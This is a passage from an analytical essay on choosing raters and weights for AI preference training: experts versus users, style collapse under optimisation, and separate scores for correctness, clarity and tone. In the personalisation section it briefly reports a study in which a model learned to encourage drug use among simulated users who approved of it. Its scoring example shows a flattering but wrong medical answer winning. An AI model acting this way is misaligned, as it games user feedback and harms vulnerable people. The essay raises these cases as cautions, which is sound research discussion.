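Expert taste may also be a professional habit. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers after revealing which passages AI had written. One said that creative-writing degrees push students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and that many students arrive having read the same books. Another compared AI's uniform voice with the uniformity the programmes encourage. If these writers are right, trained readers may agree partly because they had the same education.

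However, the trained readers could point to particular lines and explain what was wrong with them, so others could check their verdicts. They also preferred the fine-tuned passages to work by their own colleagues, so they were not simply defending their profession. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the models had trained on books by acclaimed authors whose work the programmes may also teach. The writers' taste could be a shared habit that the models had learned to satisfy.

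Experts in some fields may not share a single taste for a model to follow. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) examined judgements of business proposals, which involve technical plausibility, novelty, need and the likely market. Experts applied different but reasonable standards, and the researchers conclude that a stable expert standard may not always exist. Without one, the choice of which experts to hire would partly decide what the model learns to value.

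The strongest objection concerns the people whom experts leave out. Coyne draws on the argument that often only the people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Someone who has taken blood-pressure tablets for years may know that they cause dizziness at work, and that a brisk instruction to keep taking them would sound like a refusal to listen. Excluding such people loses information and can be unjust to them.

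This is a good reason to consult patients, including those with unusual experiences whom a proportional sample might miss. But it doesn't show that patients should vote on whether the tablets are still needed. Patients know better than any doctor how dizzy they feel, but a doctor can better judge whether another drug would avoid the dizziness.

### Against leaving it to users

Correctness should not depend on users' votes, because users can't give informed approval to an answer whose faults they can't see. Even on matters of taste, a quick choice may not reflect what they value. One of the trained writers worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said that people often go with their initial reaction when they compare short pieces without context. If trained writers do this, general readers probably do too.

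People who prefer easy prose can still know what they like. Many want an answer they can read once and act on, and overruling them because their taste is unsophisticated would be paternalistic. If developers worry that first impressions are misleading, they can ask users again after the users have finished a longer text or used a model for a month. This would measure users' own considered preferences rather than replace them with an expert's.

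A separate problem arises when developers train a single model on everyone's votes. General readers chose prompted AI passages only 57% of the time. Suppose that a model could write in either of two styles, used each half the time at first, and learned from votes that split in the same way. The formula from Shapira and colleagues' analysis then gives these results:

| Optimisation pressure, β | Share of answers in the more popular style |
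|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

At a β of 10, the style that lost 43% of the votes would almost disappear. This could happen even if nobody was mistaken, and sampling more readers would not prevent it. Expert votes would have a similar effect in favour of the experts' preferred style.

Giving different users different styles works well for fiction or tone, where one person's choice barely affects others. It works badly where a preference can harm the user. Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to encourage drug use only among the simulated users who approved of it. Personalisation also doesn't settle what to do when a preference could harm other people, such as when a user wants help writing an abusive message.

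### Separate scores, and who sets the weights

Coyne mainly recommends dividing the judgement into parts and collecting each part separately, with its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. "Helpfulness", for instance, would be split into correctness, clarity and other qualities. He acknowledges that running several pipelines would take more computing power, but cites evidence that rating qualities separately gives better results than overall ratings. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* also agreed more often on separate questions than on an overall preference.

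Using different raters for accuracy and tone has another advantage. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seemed to let a general impression affect every score they gave, so a single rater's scores for accuracy and tone may not be independent. If a doctor scores only accuracy and a patient scores only tone, neither rater's impression can affect the other's score, although a pleasant tone may still influence the doctor.

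Training then needs one number, so somebody has to combine the parts. Suppose doctors and patients give the two blood-pressure answers these scores:

| | Correctness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the patient | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agrees with the patient | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If correctness gets 60% of the weight and the other two qualities get 20% each, the correction beats the agreeing answer by 0.80 to 0.42. If correctness gets 20% and the others get 40% each, the correction loses by 0.60 to 0.74. When the other two qualities have equal weight, the agreeing answer wins whenever correctness has less than about 31% of the total. The wrong answer can therefore win even if raters judge all three qualities perfectly.

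Overall votes still involve a choice about how to weigh different qualities, because each rater applies weights without stating them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes an analysis by Buyl and colleagues in which the priority given to principles in practice differed between datasets and between raters. If raters keep choosing helpfulness over a competing principle, the model will learn that priority even if the developer's published principles don't mention it. Scoring each quality separately at least makes the weights visible, so people can argue about them.

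Coyne does not say who should set the weights. He suggests asking the same question about that decision: should it extend the designers' judgement, draw on evidence or rest on the authority of representatives?

Letting the designers decide keeps them clearly responsible. If the model persuades patients to stop taking their tablets, the company can't blame a panel of raters. But a few unelected people would then decide how millions receive medical advice. A representative group would have a better claim to make that decision, but its members might not understand what the weights do. To get round this, the group could choose general principles, which a language model then applies to individual answers. Coyne discusses an existing version of this, Collective Constitutional AI.

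But some disputes about weights are partly about facts. A developer who wants patients to stay healthy could test whether a gentler correction leads more of them to keep taking their tablets. If it does, tone deserves some weight for medical reasons, and doctors and patients who disagreed about its importance might find that they wanted the same thing. A test like this can't measure how much reassurance is worth when it doesn't affect anyone's health. That part of the decision is better suited to a representative panel or the patient's own settings.
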